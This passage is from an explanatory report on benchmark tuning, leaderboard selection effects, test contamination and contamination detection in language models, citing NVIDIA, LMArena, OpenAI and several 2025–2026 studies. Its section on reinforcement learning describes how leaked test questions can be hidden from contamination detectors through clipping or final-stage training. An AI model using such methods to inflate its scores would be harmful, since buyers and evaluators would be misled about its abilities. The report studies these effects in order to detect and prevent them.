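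The comparison with a current general model goes out of date fastest, so the company should keep the test items, expert labels and grading code in its own systems and be able to repeat the comparison whenever a new model appears. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its hosted evaluation tools to shut down on November 30, 2026, and it retires customers' fine-tuned models along with the base models they were built on. It advises customers switching models to run representative requests through both and compare their outputs, speed and cost.

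## Tuning for general benchmarks

A developer that sells one model to everybody can't build its test from one group's messages, as a support team can, so it relies on public benchmarks. The developer uses them to report results, but they also influence which tasks the model trains on, how much of each kind of training it gets and which saved version the developer keeps.

### How NVIDIA used benchmarks

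*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report by the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes all of these uses. Super, the larger of its two open-weight models, has 120 billion parameters.

To improve Super's financial research, NVIDIA built practice tasks aimed at the abilities measured by Finance Agent, a benchmark from the testing company Vals.ai. A teacher model wrote analyst-style questions about the official filings of S&P 500 companies, and automatic checks removed those without a reliable answer. NVIDIA also compared its questions with the benchmark's list of categories and filled the gaps by varying the companies, reporting periods and types of filing. Super used the same search and submission tools in training as in evaluation, so that unfamiliar tools wouldn't lower its score.

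Like several other developers in 2026, NVIDIA trained specialist models and then merged what they had learned into a single model. One specialist learned to crop, zoom and compare images. NVIDIA used accuracy on three public benchmarks, V*, HRBench8K and BabyVision, to choose among this specialist's saved versions.

NVIDIA also used benchmarks to help set the training mixture for the merger. The final model answered prompts from each field, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of the specialist in that field. Some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell, while others rose slowly, so NVIDIA split the merger into two stages. The first gave 35% of the prompts to agent tasks and 25% to reasoning, which improved quickly. The second concentrated on vision and on chat quality, for which the report gives "LMArena-style evaluations" as an example. LMArena ranks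 models by asking members of the public to vote between two anonymous answers.

The chat specialist was trained mainly with RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. Tuning for general benchmarks can therefore include a lot of human feedback, but the people giving it judge general chat rather than one organisation's work.

The reported score depends on how the developer runs the test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, Super scored 62.7% in an ordinary run and 71.9% when several copies worked on each task in parallel and the system checked their results. NVIDIA gives both figures and publishes its settings, but comparing the higher figure with a rival's ordinary score would mislead a buyer.

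*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes using a large suite of benchmarks to make decisions about pre-training and keeping four others aside to check for overfitting to the suite. The four served as a public version of a company's untouched final test.

### Four ways to raise a score

People often use "training to the test" for four practices that have different effects. They might look like this for a finance benchmark:

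| Practice | Example | What a higher score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Practising the skill | Training on new questions about company filings | The model is better at this kind of work |
| Training on the format | Teaching the model to use the benchmark's tools and answer layout | The model loses fewer points to unfamiliar conventions, but may know no more about finance |
| Selecting versions by score | Testing 20 saved versions and keeping the best | The chosen version is partly better and partly lucky |
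| Training on the questions | Including the benchmark's own questions, or close paraphrases, in the training data | The model may only have memorised the answers |

The first two are hard to separate, because a model can't search company filings without learning to use some search tool. Training on a format is also useful if customers work in the same format. Few people would object to either practice, but training on the questions makes the score meaningless, even if it's accidental.

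Developers can check practice tasks for copied benchmark questions before training. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 practice tasks with 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. This kind of check can catch reused questions, but it doesn't settle how closely practice tasks may resemble the test. Tasks written to match a benchmark's categories without copying its questions could easily pass.

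### Giving every model the same practice

If some developers prepare their models for a type of test and others don't, the scores partly measure preparation. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied how much this matters. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training, short of training on its questions. Examples include adding question-and-answer text to the pre-training data and choosing pre-training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and nearly impossible to detect from outside. Their solution is to give every model the same large amount of task-specific training before testing it.

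They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They chose November 2023 as a dividing line because developers' reports had begun to mention such preparation around then. To compare newer and older models fairly, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

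where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pre-training, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. The lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems to prepare for GSM8K. The lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some rose from chance level to well above it.

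As a check, they fine-tuned copies of only the older models. The copies gained a lead over the originals similar to that of the newer models, and it disappeared after both groups received further training.

Another experiment showed that much of the difference on MMLU came from the format. In a multiple-choice test, the model sees four options and picks a letter. In a completion test, it sees only the question, and a program checks which of the four answers the model is most likely to write next. The researchers ran three benchmarks both ways:

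| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models: completion | Gap: multiple choice | Gap: multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC (school science) | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Memorisation of the questions can't easily explain this pattern, because the gap on ARC and HellaSwag appeared only when the researchers changed the format. Newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more than older ones.

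The adjustment also changed how model families compared. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 clearly beat Meta's Llama 2, and every model in the older Pythia family scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families scored about the same for a given amount of computation.

The newer models may still be more useful, since someone who wants to solve maths problems today benefits from a model that has already practised them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also note that Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computation to pre-train but costs far more to run. Unlike the ordinary score, which measures what a model does now, their adjusted score measures what it could do after practice. They found similar patterns in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, but the study predates the large-scale reinforcement learning that now dominates post-training. Their formula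 counts only pre-training computation, so it would need changing before anyone applied it to the models of late 2026.

The result matters most to an organisation that already plans to train a model. The base model with the best public score may not be the best after training, so a support team choosing between three open-weight models should briefly fine-tune each on its own examples before comparing them.

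### The Leaderboard Illusion

LMArena's leaderboard, originally called Chatbot Arena, seems harder to prepare for than a fixed test, because users type whatever they like and vote for the better of two answers. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which reward models also use. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of two million contests and argued that the largest developers had two advantages. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

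The first advantage was private testing. A developer could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see their scores and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 such versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

The second advantage was data, because a developer whose model takes part in a contest can record what the user asked. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Testing private versions increases a developer's share. When Cohere tested three versions instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts help developers prepare for new contests, because about 7% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word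 in January.

To measure what such data is worth, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of the training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
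|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve the MMLU score. This is in effect task-specific training, where the task is to write answers that visitors to one website prefer. Singh and colleagues call the result overfitting, but a company would welcome it if the prompts came from its own customers.

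### The operators' reply

The leaderboard's operators, now called Arena, disputed several of these findings. They correctly objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a model as the judge, so a gain there isn't a gain in human votes. ArenaHard rankings closely match the site's own across many models, but they may not match for models trained on arena data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the data helps on similar prompts, though only weak evidence of how many places a model would climb on the leaderboard.

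Arena also objected that open models had received 40.9% of the contests, not 8.8%. The difference is mostly one of definition, because the 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. Adding the open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' estimate to nearly 39%.

The dispute over private testing was more serious. In one passage, Singh and colleagues say that privately testing 10 versions of a model could raise the best score by about 100 points. In another, they say that testing 20 could raise it by about 50. Both figures come from a simulation, and Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread arbitrarily. Arena estimated that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each.

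A later study supports the lower figure. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) calculates the expected gain from publishing the best of $K$ equally good versions as

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)] \times \sigma$$

where the $Z$s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the typical random error in a score. For 27 versions, the first part is about 2. In a sample with around 160 votes per model, the gain was 45 points. But models typically have 3,464 votes when they join the leaderboard, which makes the random error about 4.6 times smaller and cuts the gain to 10 points. A model with a 10-point lead should win only 51.4% of its contests, though this can still be enough to change places near the top.

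Singh and colleagues had also entered the same model twice, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052. Arena answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores didn't really differ. The gap is random variation, but a developer who may publish only the higher score can still benefit from it.

New votes remove the advantage a model gained through luck in private testing, but not the advantage of choosing a version that users prefer. Cohere also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. The first probably does appeal more to the site's users, and a developer that picks it will keep that lead. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it is also the best model for a hospital depends on how far the hospital's staff share the preferences of the site's users.

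The model a company enters on a leaderboard can differ from the one it releases. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard that was, according to an LMArena statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and added the downloadable version to the site separately.

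LMArena's first response to the paper disappointed Willison because it didn't address the hidden scores, which could also have shown the public how well each developer was doing. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting how many versions each developer could test at once. The operators did neither. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The label stayed until 2,000 new votes had come in. Under the April 2026 policy, Arena labels the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several versions privately and receive conversation data to help improve their models. The new label addresses lucky scores, but the developers who test most still learn most about what the site's users ask.

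### Luck at the top of fixed benchmarks

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even if no developer hides anything, just as a company's score is when the company keeps the best of many versions. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again on each. It measured how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on the full benchmark, then adjusted the figure because the full benchmark has more tasks.

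On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. The method estimated their true score at 78.3%, and the test couldn't determine the order of the 13 models in the leading group. The benchmark's record rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, which is less than the estimated 0.9 points that luck added to the top score. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

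Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found that in 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of models with public weights, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even before allowing for selection among private versions. They also found that this selection inflates a score less than the number of versions suggests, because versions of one model make many of the same mistakes. In their examples, 27 related versions inflated the score as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would.

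Published margins of error can also be too narrow. Those on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and the intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to the command line, and the intervals then overlapped for all 16 pairs.

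A buyer can still learn a lot from a 20-point difference between models, but a one-point difference between neighbours in the ranking is almost no evidence of which model is better at the benchmark, let alone at the buyer's own work.

### What a general score predicts

A model's scores on some general benchmarks predict its scores on others fairly well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used the scores of older models to predict those of newly released ones. For eight models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, five known scores per model were enough to predict the rest with a typical error of 3 to 8 points, and with ten the error was below 4 points. Models that are good at one public test therefore tend to be good at others, either because the tests share underlying skills or because developers prepare for all of them. But these benchmarks were all public, and an organisation's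 own standards may have little in common with them.

Chemistry allows a direct test because the Novartis chemists' choices between pairs of molecules are public. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) built ChemBench, a benchmark of 2,788 chemistry questions. They included 1,000 of the Novartis pairs and asked general models which compound in each pair they preferred, the same question the chemists had been asked.

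On 236 other questions selected from ChemBench, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best of 19 human experts. On the Novartis pairs, the models mostly failed to match the chemists' choices, and their answers were "often indistinguishable from random guessing". Mirza and colleagues suggest preference tuning as a remedy, though they didn't try it. The small network that Choung and colleagues had trained on those choices did clearly better than guessing.

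The chemists' disagreements limit the score that any model could reach. If both compounds in a pair are equally likely to be chosen, the kappas of 0.32 and 0.40 from their trial rounds mean that two chemists agreed on 66–70% of pairs. A general model guessing at random would agree with a chemist on 50%, only 16–20 percentage points less. The models also date from 2024, so the result can't show how models from late 2026 would do. Newer models may be better at chemistry, but that alone wouldn't let them predict what a particular group of chemists likes.

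Even within a field, a model that does well on one kind of question may do poorly on another. GPT-4 correctly answered 71% of a sample of questions from a German certification exam on hazardous chemicals, while human experts answered 3% correctly, yet models did poorly on chemical safety overall. The o1-preview model had a higher average score than every expert, but it correctly answered only 22% of questions about how many signals a molecule would produce in a standard laboratory measurement.

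A general benchmark score is probably most informative about tasks that rely on explicit rules and public knowledge, such as finding a figure in a company's accounts. NVIDIA's finance training might well help an analyst who mainly does this kind of work, but it is unlikely to teach a model which news stories Bridgewater's investors find interesting, because company filings don't contain that information.

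### The two approaches side by side

| | Task-specific training | Benchmark-oriented tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Good results on one organisation's task | High scores across many public tests |
| Raters | The organisation's experts or users | Contractors, the public, and often programs or other models |
| Prompts | Real cases from the organisation's work | A broad mixture, with many written by models to cover the tested skills |
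| Reward | Agreement with experts' labels, preferences or rubrics, or users' reactions | Checkable answers, general preference models and graders |
| Test | Held-out cases from the same work, and live trials | Public benchmarks and leaderboards |
| Who can see the test | Only the organisation | Anyone, including rival developers |
| Typical failure | The model learns the raters' mistakes or habits, and may get worse at other things | The score rises more than the usefulness, through practice with the format, lucky selection or leaked questions |

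Publishing a test makes it easier to game, but it also lets people compare models without testing each one themselves. A university that wants to know which of 50 models can handle Korean or write working code can look up an answer in minutes, while testing all 50 on its own cases would take weeks of staff time. The comparison is rough, but it is usually good enough to rule out most of the candidates.

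The other strength of general benchmarks is that outsiders can check the results. Researchers could spot the weak baselines in reinforcement learning papers because other teams had run the same public tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could retest 56 models because the questions and weights were public, and Singh and colleagues could criticise Chatbot Arena partly because its operators release voting data. Bridgewater's 84.7% on its six document tasks may be just as accurate as public benchmark scores, but nobody outside the firm can rerun the test, check the labels or try a different model on it.

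## How benchmark questions enter training data

Anyone can download a public test's questions to check a score, and people assembling training data can collect the same files. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Some developers may contaminate their data on purpose to climb a leaderboard, but it often happens by accident, and the people training the model may never notice.

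### Four routes

The simplest route is through a web crawler. Researchers post a benchmark online, other people copy it into their own projects, and someone writes a blog post working through the hardest questions. The crawler collects all these pages for pre-training, so a developer who removes the original file still has the copies. Sometimes the answers were online before the benchmark existed. SWE-bench takes its programming problems from the public history of 12 open-source projects, and that history also contains the programmers' fixes.

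Reworded benchmark questions enter training data through synthetic data. A teacher model that was trained on a benchmark, or is given a leaked question to vary, can write the same problem in other words. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes several cases that NVIDIA caught in its own data. Problems from the maths benchmark MATH-500 appeared in Chinese, and some asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. Chat prompts from a benchmark appeared in seven other languages in collections of RLHF prompts.

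Developers combine post-training datasets from many sources, some of which are themselves mixtures, and this makes leaked benchmark questions harder to trace. NVIDIA found task descriptions from Terminal-Bench almost word for word in reinforcement learning prompts for agents, with different file paths and some set-up instructions added at the start.

Test questions can also enter training data when people type them into commercial services. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a review of published research on closed models, calls this "indirect data leaking". Researchers can test a closed model only by sending it the questions, and if the provider trains on users' conversations, a later version may learn those questions. The review found that researchers sometimes leaked data when they could have avoided it. Whether this can happen today depends on the provider's terms, the type of account and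 its settings, so a team should read the current terms for the exact service it uses before sending any test items.

### Copies, paraphrases and shared sources

Suppose a benchmark asks: "A taxi charges $3 plus $2 per kilometre. What does a 7-kilometre ride cost?"

| Type of contamination | What the training data contain |
|---|---|
| Exact | The same question, perhaps inside a longer document |
| Paraphrased | The same problem in French, or with a minibus instead of a taxi |
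| Same-source | The taxi company's price list, from which the benchmark's author took the example |

A search for matching words finds the first type easily but usually misses the other two. Same-source contamination is also the hardest to define. Training on the price list gives a model an advantage on this question, but it is also an ordinary way to learn about prices.

A training problem about a taxi that charges $4 plus $3 per kilometre raises a similar difficulty. NVIDIA's checks can count it as contamination if it uses the same method as a test question and differs only in its numbers, but they remove it only if the unfair advantage looks severe. A model that has practised 10,000 taxi problems may do as well on the test question as one that has memorised it.

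### Following a leak through training

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained clean and contaminated versions of four small base models, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Google's Gemma 3, with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters. Each version received another 25 billion tokens of pre-training. For the contaminated versions, the first 2 billion of those tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K (school maths) and MBPP (short Python programs). The researchers then trained both versions with either SFT or GRPO, using only the benchmarks' official training questions.

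To check whether a higher score reflected real ability, they also tested the models on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval, another Python test.

| Stage | Contaminated model's lead on the leaked test | Lead on the related test |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the leaked questions | Large, especially on code | Not reported |
| After the rest of the 25 billion tokens | Close to zero | Close to zero |
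| After clean SFT | Mostly 2 to 4 points | Almost none |
| After clean GRPO | 2 to 4 points, usually less than after SFT | Smaller, but above zero |

More pre-training therefore hid the leak's effect but did not remove it. A developer who compared scores only at the end of pre-training would have concluded that the leak did no harm, but post-training on clean questions brought back the advantage from the leak. In larger models, SFT widened the gap between the leads on GSM8K and GSMPlus, while GRPO narrowed it.

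The individual gaps are small for tests of this size. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the 95% margin of error on a difference between two separately measured scores is roughly 3 to 4 points. For MBPP, which has 500 questions, it is about 6 points. Kocyigit and Yildirim didn't pair the results by question, which would have narrowed these margins, and they didn't account for variation between training runs. Nearly every model and method moved in the same direction, which is more convincing evidence than the individual gaps.

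They suggest that GRPO turned some of the leaked material into more general skill, because it also raised scores on the related tests. The maths result supports this only weakly, since memorising a GSM8K question could help with an altered version of it. HumanEval is a better check because its problems are separate from MBPP's. The experiment also can't show how much five copies would matter in a much larger model or among trillions of tokens.

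### Why reinforcement learning hides a leak

Leaks in post-training data can have a bigger effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, took half the questions from each of six maths and science benchmarks and added them, with a stronger model's worked answers, to the SFT data of two models. They then ran GRPO on clean questions. These are average scores on the six benchmarks:

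| Model and stage | Clean SFT data | Contaminated SFT data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B after SFT | 38.4% | 47.2% | 8.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B after SFT and GRPO | 40.5% | 45.6% | 5.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | 33.3% | 40.7% | 7.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT and GRPO | 35.4% | 41.7% | 6.3 points |

Most of the false gain survived GRPO, but it became much harder to detect. Most detectors rely on a model's tendency to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on. Wang and colleagues had each contaminated model write eight answers to every question, then tested whether ten detectors could tell the leaked half of the benchmark from the other half. They scored the detectors by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

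On Qwen, the best detector was LiRA, which needs data like the model's training data. Its AUROC fell from 0.89 before GRPO to 0.80 after it. The average AUROC of the three best detectors that need no such data fell from 0.73 to 0.58, and longer GRPO training brought their scores close to 0.5. Extra SFT on clean data didn't hide the leak, so the model wasn't simply forgetting the questions.

The researchers traced the effect to clipping, the limit that GRPO and PPO place on how far one update can change a token's probability. They switched it on and off in two reinforcement learning methods and measured how well a simple probability-based detector still worked:

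| Training after the leak | AUROC without clipping | AUROC with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – |
| RAFT++ (trains on the model's own correct answers) | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| GRPO | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The proposed explanation is that a model's correct answers to unfamiliar questions are more varied and include more improbable ones. Clipping weakens the influence of those improbable answers, so training mostly reinforces the model's usual way of answering. The model's confidence on unfamiliar questions then rises towards its confidence on leaked ones, which shrinks the difference that detectors use. The mathematical argument relies on simplifying assumptions, but the experiment supports it well.

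A developer could hide a leak even without reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues took models that could already reason well and trained them on benchmark questions as a last step. The average score of one 8-billion-parameter model rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet nearly all the leak detectors performed close to random guessing. The models also became more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen, so some of the gain may have come from practice with that type of question rather than from memory.

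### Asking for a second solution

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, looked for questions that had leaked into the reinforcement learning data itself. Detectors that look for high probabilities do badly here because reinforcement learning rewards successful answers and never trains the model to reproduce a given text. But it does tend to narrow the model to a few ways of solving a problem it has practised. Tao and colleagues' method, Self-Critique, tests for this in three steps:

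1. The model solves the problem by choosing the most probable token each time. The method records how uncertain it was at each token.
2. The model sees its first solution and has to produce a different one. The method records its uncertainty again.
3. The method compares the two records. If they are very similar, the model probably couldn't leave the path it had learned, which suggests that the problem was in its training data.

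The measure of uncertainty at token $t$ is entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two sequences of entropies, the contamination score is

$$\cos(E_1, E_2) \times \frac{\min(|E_1|, |E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|, |E_2|)}$$

with zeros added to the shorter sequence before the comparison. The second part lowers the score when the solutions differ in length. For example, a similarity of 0.9 between solutions of 400 and 500 tokens gives 0.72.

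To test Self-Critique, the researchers added half the problems from two years of AIME, an American maths competition, to a large set of reinforcement learning problems, and did something similar with two kinds of logic puzzle. Self-Critique's average AUROC was 0.70 on a Qwen model and 0.64 on a DeepSeek maths model, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best earlier method.

This is progress, but an AUROC of 0.70 means a leaked problem gets a higher score than a clean one only 70% of the time. Each year of AIME has 30 problems, so the 0.72 for AIME 2024 has a margin of error of almost 0.2 either way. The method also needs problems known to be clean for comparison, which an outsider may not have.

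The leaks it looks for may also be less harmful than leaks in SFT data, where the model trains on full worked answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding benchmark questions to a short run of reinforcement learning did not significantly change scores.

### Searching the data

A developer can search its training data directly, which gives much better evidence than questioning a finished model. NVIDIA checked the post-training data for Nemotron 3.5 against 30 benchmarks in four steps:

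1. It reduced each training sample to its problem statement and removed standard text that recurs throughout a dataset.
2. It compared the sample with every benchmark question in two ways, by counting shared runs of 8 and 13 words and by measuring similarity of meaning with an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers.
3. It sent the closest pairs to Claude Opus 4.6, which decided whether each was a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or harmless. Claude also rated the unfair advantage from 0 to 4.
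4. It removed any sample that Claude judged to be contaminated with a rating of 3 or 4.

This removed 20,671 samples, 14,793 from the SFT data and 5,878 from the reinforcement learning data. The removed samples made up about 0.09% of the total but matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of those checked. Two-thirds of the matched questions came from MMLU-Pro, a large benchmark. A quarter of the problems in MATH-500 had a match, while eight benchmarks, mostly recent ones, had none.

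To measure what the process misses, NVIDIA altered questions from two benchmarks in 13 ways and mixed them with similar questions from other benchmarks. These are the shares of altered questions it caught:

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 93% |
| Translation | 95% | 79% |
| Rewriting as a more general problem | 74% | 65% |
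| Random words removed | 67% | 55% |

Word matching alone found only 26% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions. Claude found 87.5% and wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. Some of the misses are harmless, because a heavily altered question may no longer reveal anything about the original.

The search covered only post-training data, so it couldn't find copies in the pre-training corpus. The 30 benchmarks also didn't include Finance Agent or the three benchmarks NVIDIA used to choose its vision specialist. NVIDIA didn't train a second model on the uncleaned data, so nobody knows how many points the removed samples would have added.

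Searching training data for benchmark questions by similarity of meaning can produce false matches in specialised fields. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, searched public post-training datasets for questions from cybersecurity benchmarks. In the general-purpose dataset Alpaca, an embedding model matched 33.2% of the questions in one benchmark, but a language model that checked the matches confirmed only 2.2%. Unrelated questions about security can look alike because they share so much vocabulary.

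The researchers, at the network equipment maker Cisco, also found through exact matching that Primus-Reasoning, a dataset for training security models, contains 83.1% of the questions in each of two parts of the benchmark CTIBench. The dataset's creators openly built it from CTIBench tasks, but a security team that downloads it as part of a larger mixture could easily miss this. If the team trained on the mixture and then used CTIBench to choose a model, the scores would mostly reflect memorized questions.

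### The end of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, SWE-bench Verified was one of the most widely quoted tests of programming ability. In February, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Part of the problem was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that the description left out.

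The other problem was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini reproduced the fix, with the correct line numbers, from only the task's ID number.

Together, the two problems favour models that were trained on the answers. One task's tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly ask for. While solving the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had gained this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who had never seen the fix would probably have failed the tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

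OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* that OpenAI withdrew this recommendation on July 8. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in the eight months before OpenAI's new audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI estimated in the audit that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Models must therefore have passed some broken tasks, either because weak tests accepted incomplete fixes or because the models guessed or remembered what the tests required.

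The scores haven't disappeared. NVIDIA still reported results on both benchmarks in October 2026, so buyers will keep seeing them.

### How a private test leaks

The travel company's own test avoids most of these problems. Its messages were never on the web, and no outside developer has a reason to practise on them. But it can still leak in several ways:

- **Model providers.** Every test of a closed model sends the questions to its provider. If the company also uses a closed model as the judge, it may send the correct answers too.
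- **Contractors.** A labelling firm may keep the examples and reuse them for another client, or one of its workers may paste a difficult message into a public chatbot.
- **Publication.** A university might release its test alongside a paper, and someone else might add it to a training set. The Novartis chemists' choices, for example, are already in ChemBench.
- **Reuse inside the company.** An engineer exports every resolved conversation from the summer to train the next model, without knowing that 400 of them are the final test.

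The last of these is probably the most damaging. A provider that trained on the messages would mix them with a huge amount of other text, and in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment even five copies produced a lead of only a few points. The company's own training set, by contrast, might have just 5,000 examples, each with the correct answer. The company can guard against this by keeping a list of the test messages' identification numbers and setting the training program not to run if it finds any of them. It should then search for near-copies, because exported messages often lose their numbers.

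Contracts can limit the other leaks. The company can forbid contractors from keeping or reusing its examples, and choose a provider that agrees not to train on its inputs. It can also test an open-weight model on its own computers, so the examples aren't sent to anyone.

### What each protection misses

| Protection | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access, for example with a password | Web crawlers | Copying by people who have access, or a provider keeping what it receives |
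| A marker string, a unique code in every copy of the test | Accidental use by developers who search for the code and discard those files | Paraphrases, translations, copies without the code, and developers who don't check |
| Writing new questions | Memorised answers to the old ones | Same-source contamination, and leaks after the first use |
| A dated split, which tests only on material newer than the model's training data | Copies that existed before the cut-off date | Old questions that someone has republished, and later updates to the model |

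OpenAI recommends passwords and marker strings for published tests, but it also wants experts to write more tests privately. Private tests cost more, and if an expert bases a new question on a well-known case, the model's training data may already include many accounts of that case.

Dated splits suit the travel company because it receives new messages every day. However, the company has to check the cut-off date of every training stage, since a model with an old pre-training corpus may have been post-trained last month. New messages can also contain old text, such as an airline's standard notice.

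None of these measures helps if a model can look up the answer during the test. NVIDIA turned off web search for its SWE-bench runs, and in some tests on SWE-bench Pro it also deleted the project history that contains the fixes. A support team whose model can search old tickets should remove the test customers' tickets before testing, because they may contain the support agent's original reply.

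## Effects outside the trained task

A private test covers only the task the team trained for, so it can miss damage elsewhere even if the test has not leaked. Regression tests can detect this damage, but only if the team knows what to look for. Researchers have found lost skills, weaker refusals, harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects and more convincing wrong answers in narrowly trained models. Some of these experiments resemble a company's project much more closely than others.

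### Why a model forgets

A model uses the same weights to write refund replies, Spanish and Python. Training it to make an agent's refund reply more probable changes those weights, and the loss function doesn't measure the effect on Spanish or Python. When a model's earlier skills get much worse, this is called catastrophic forgetting.

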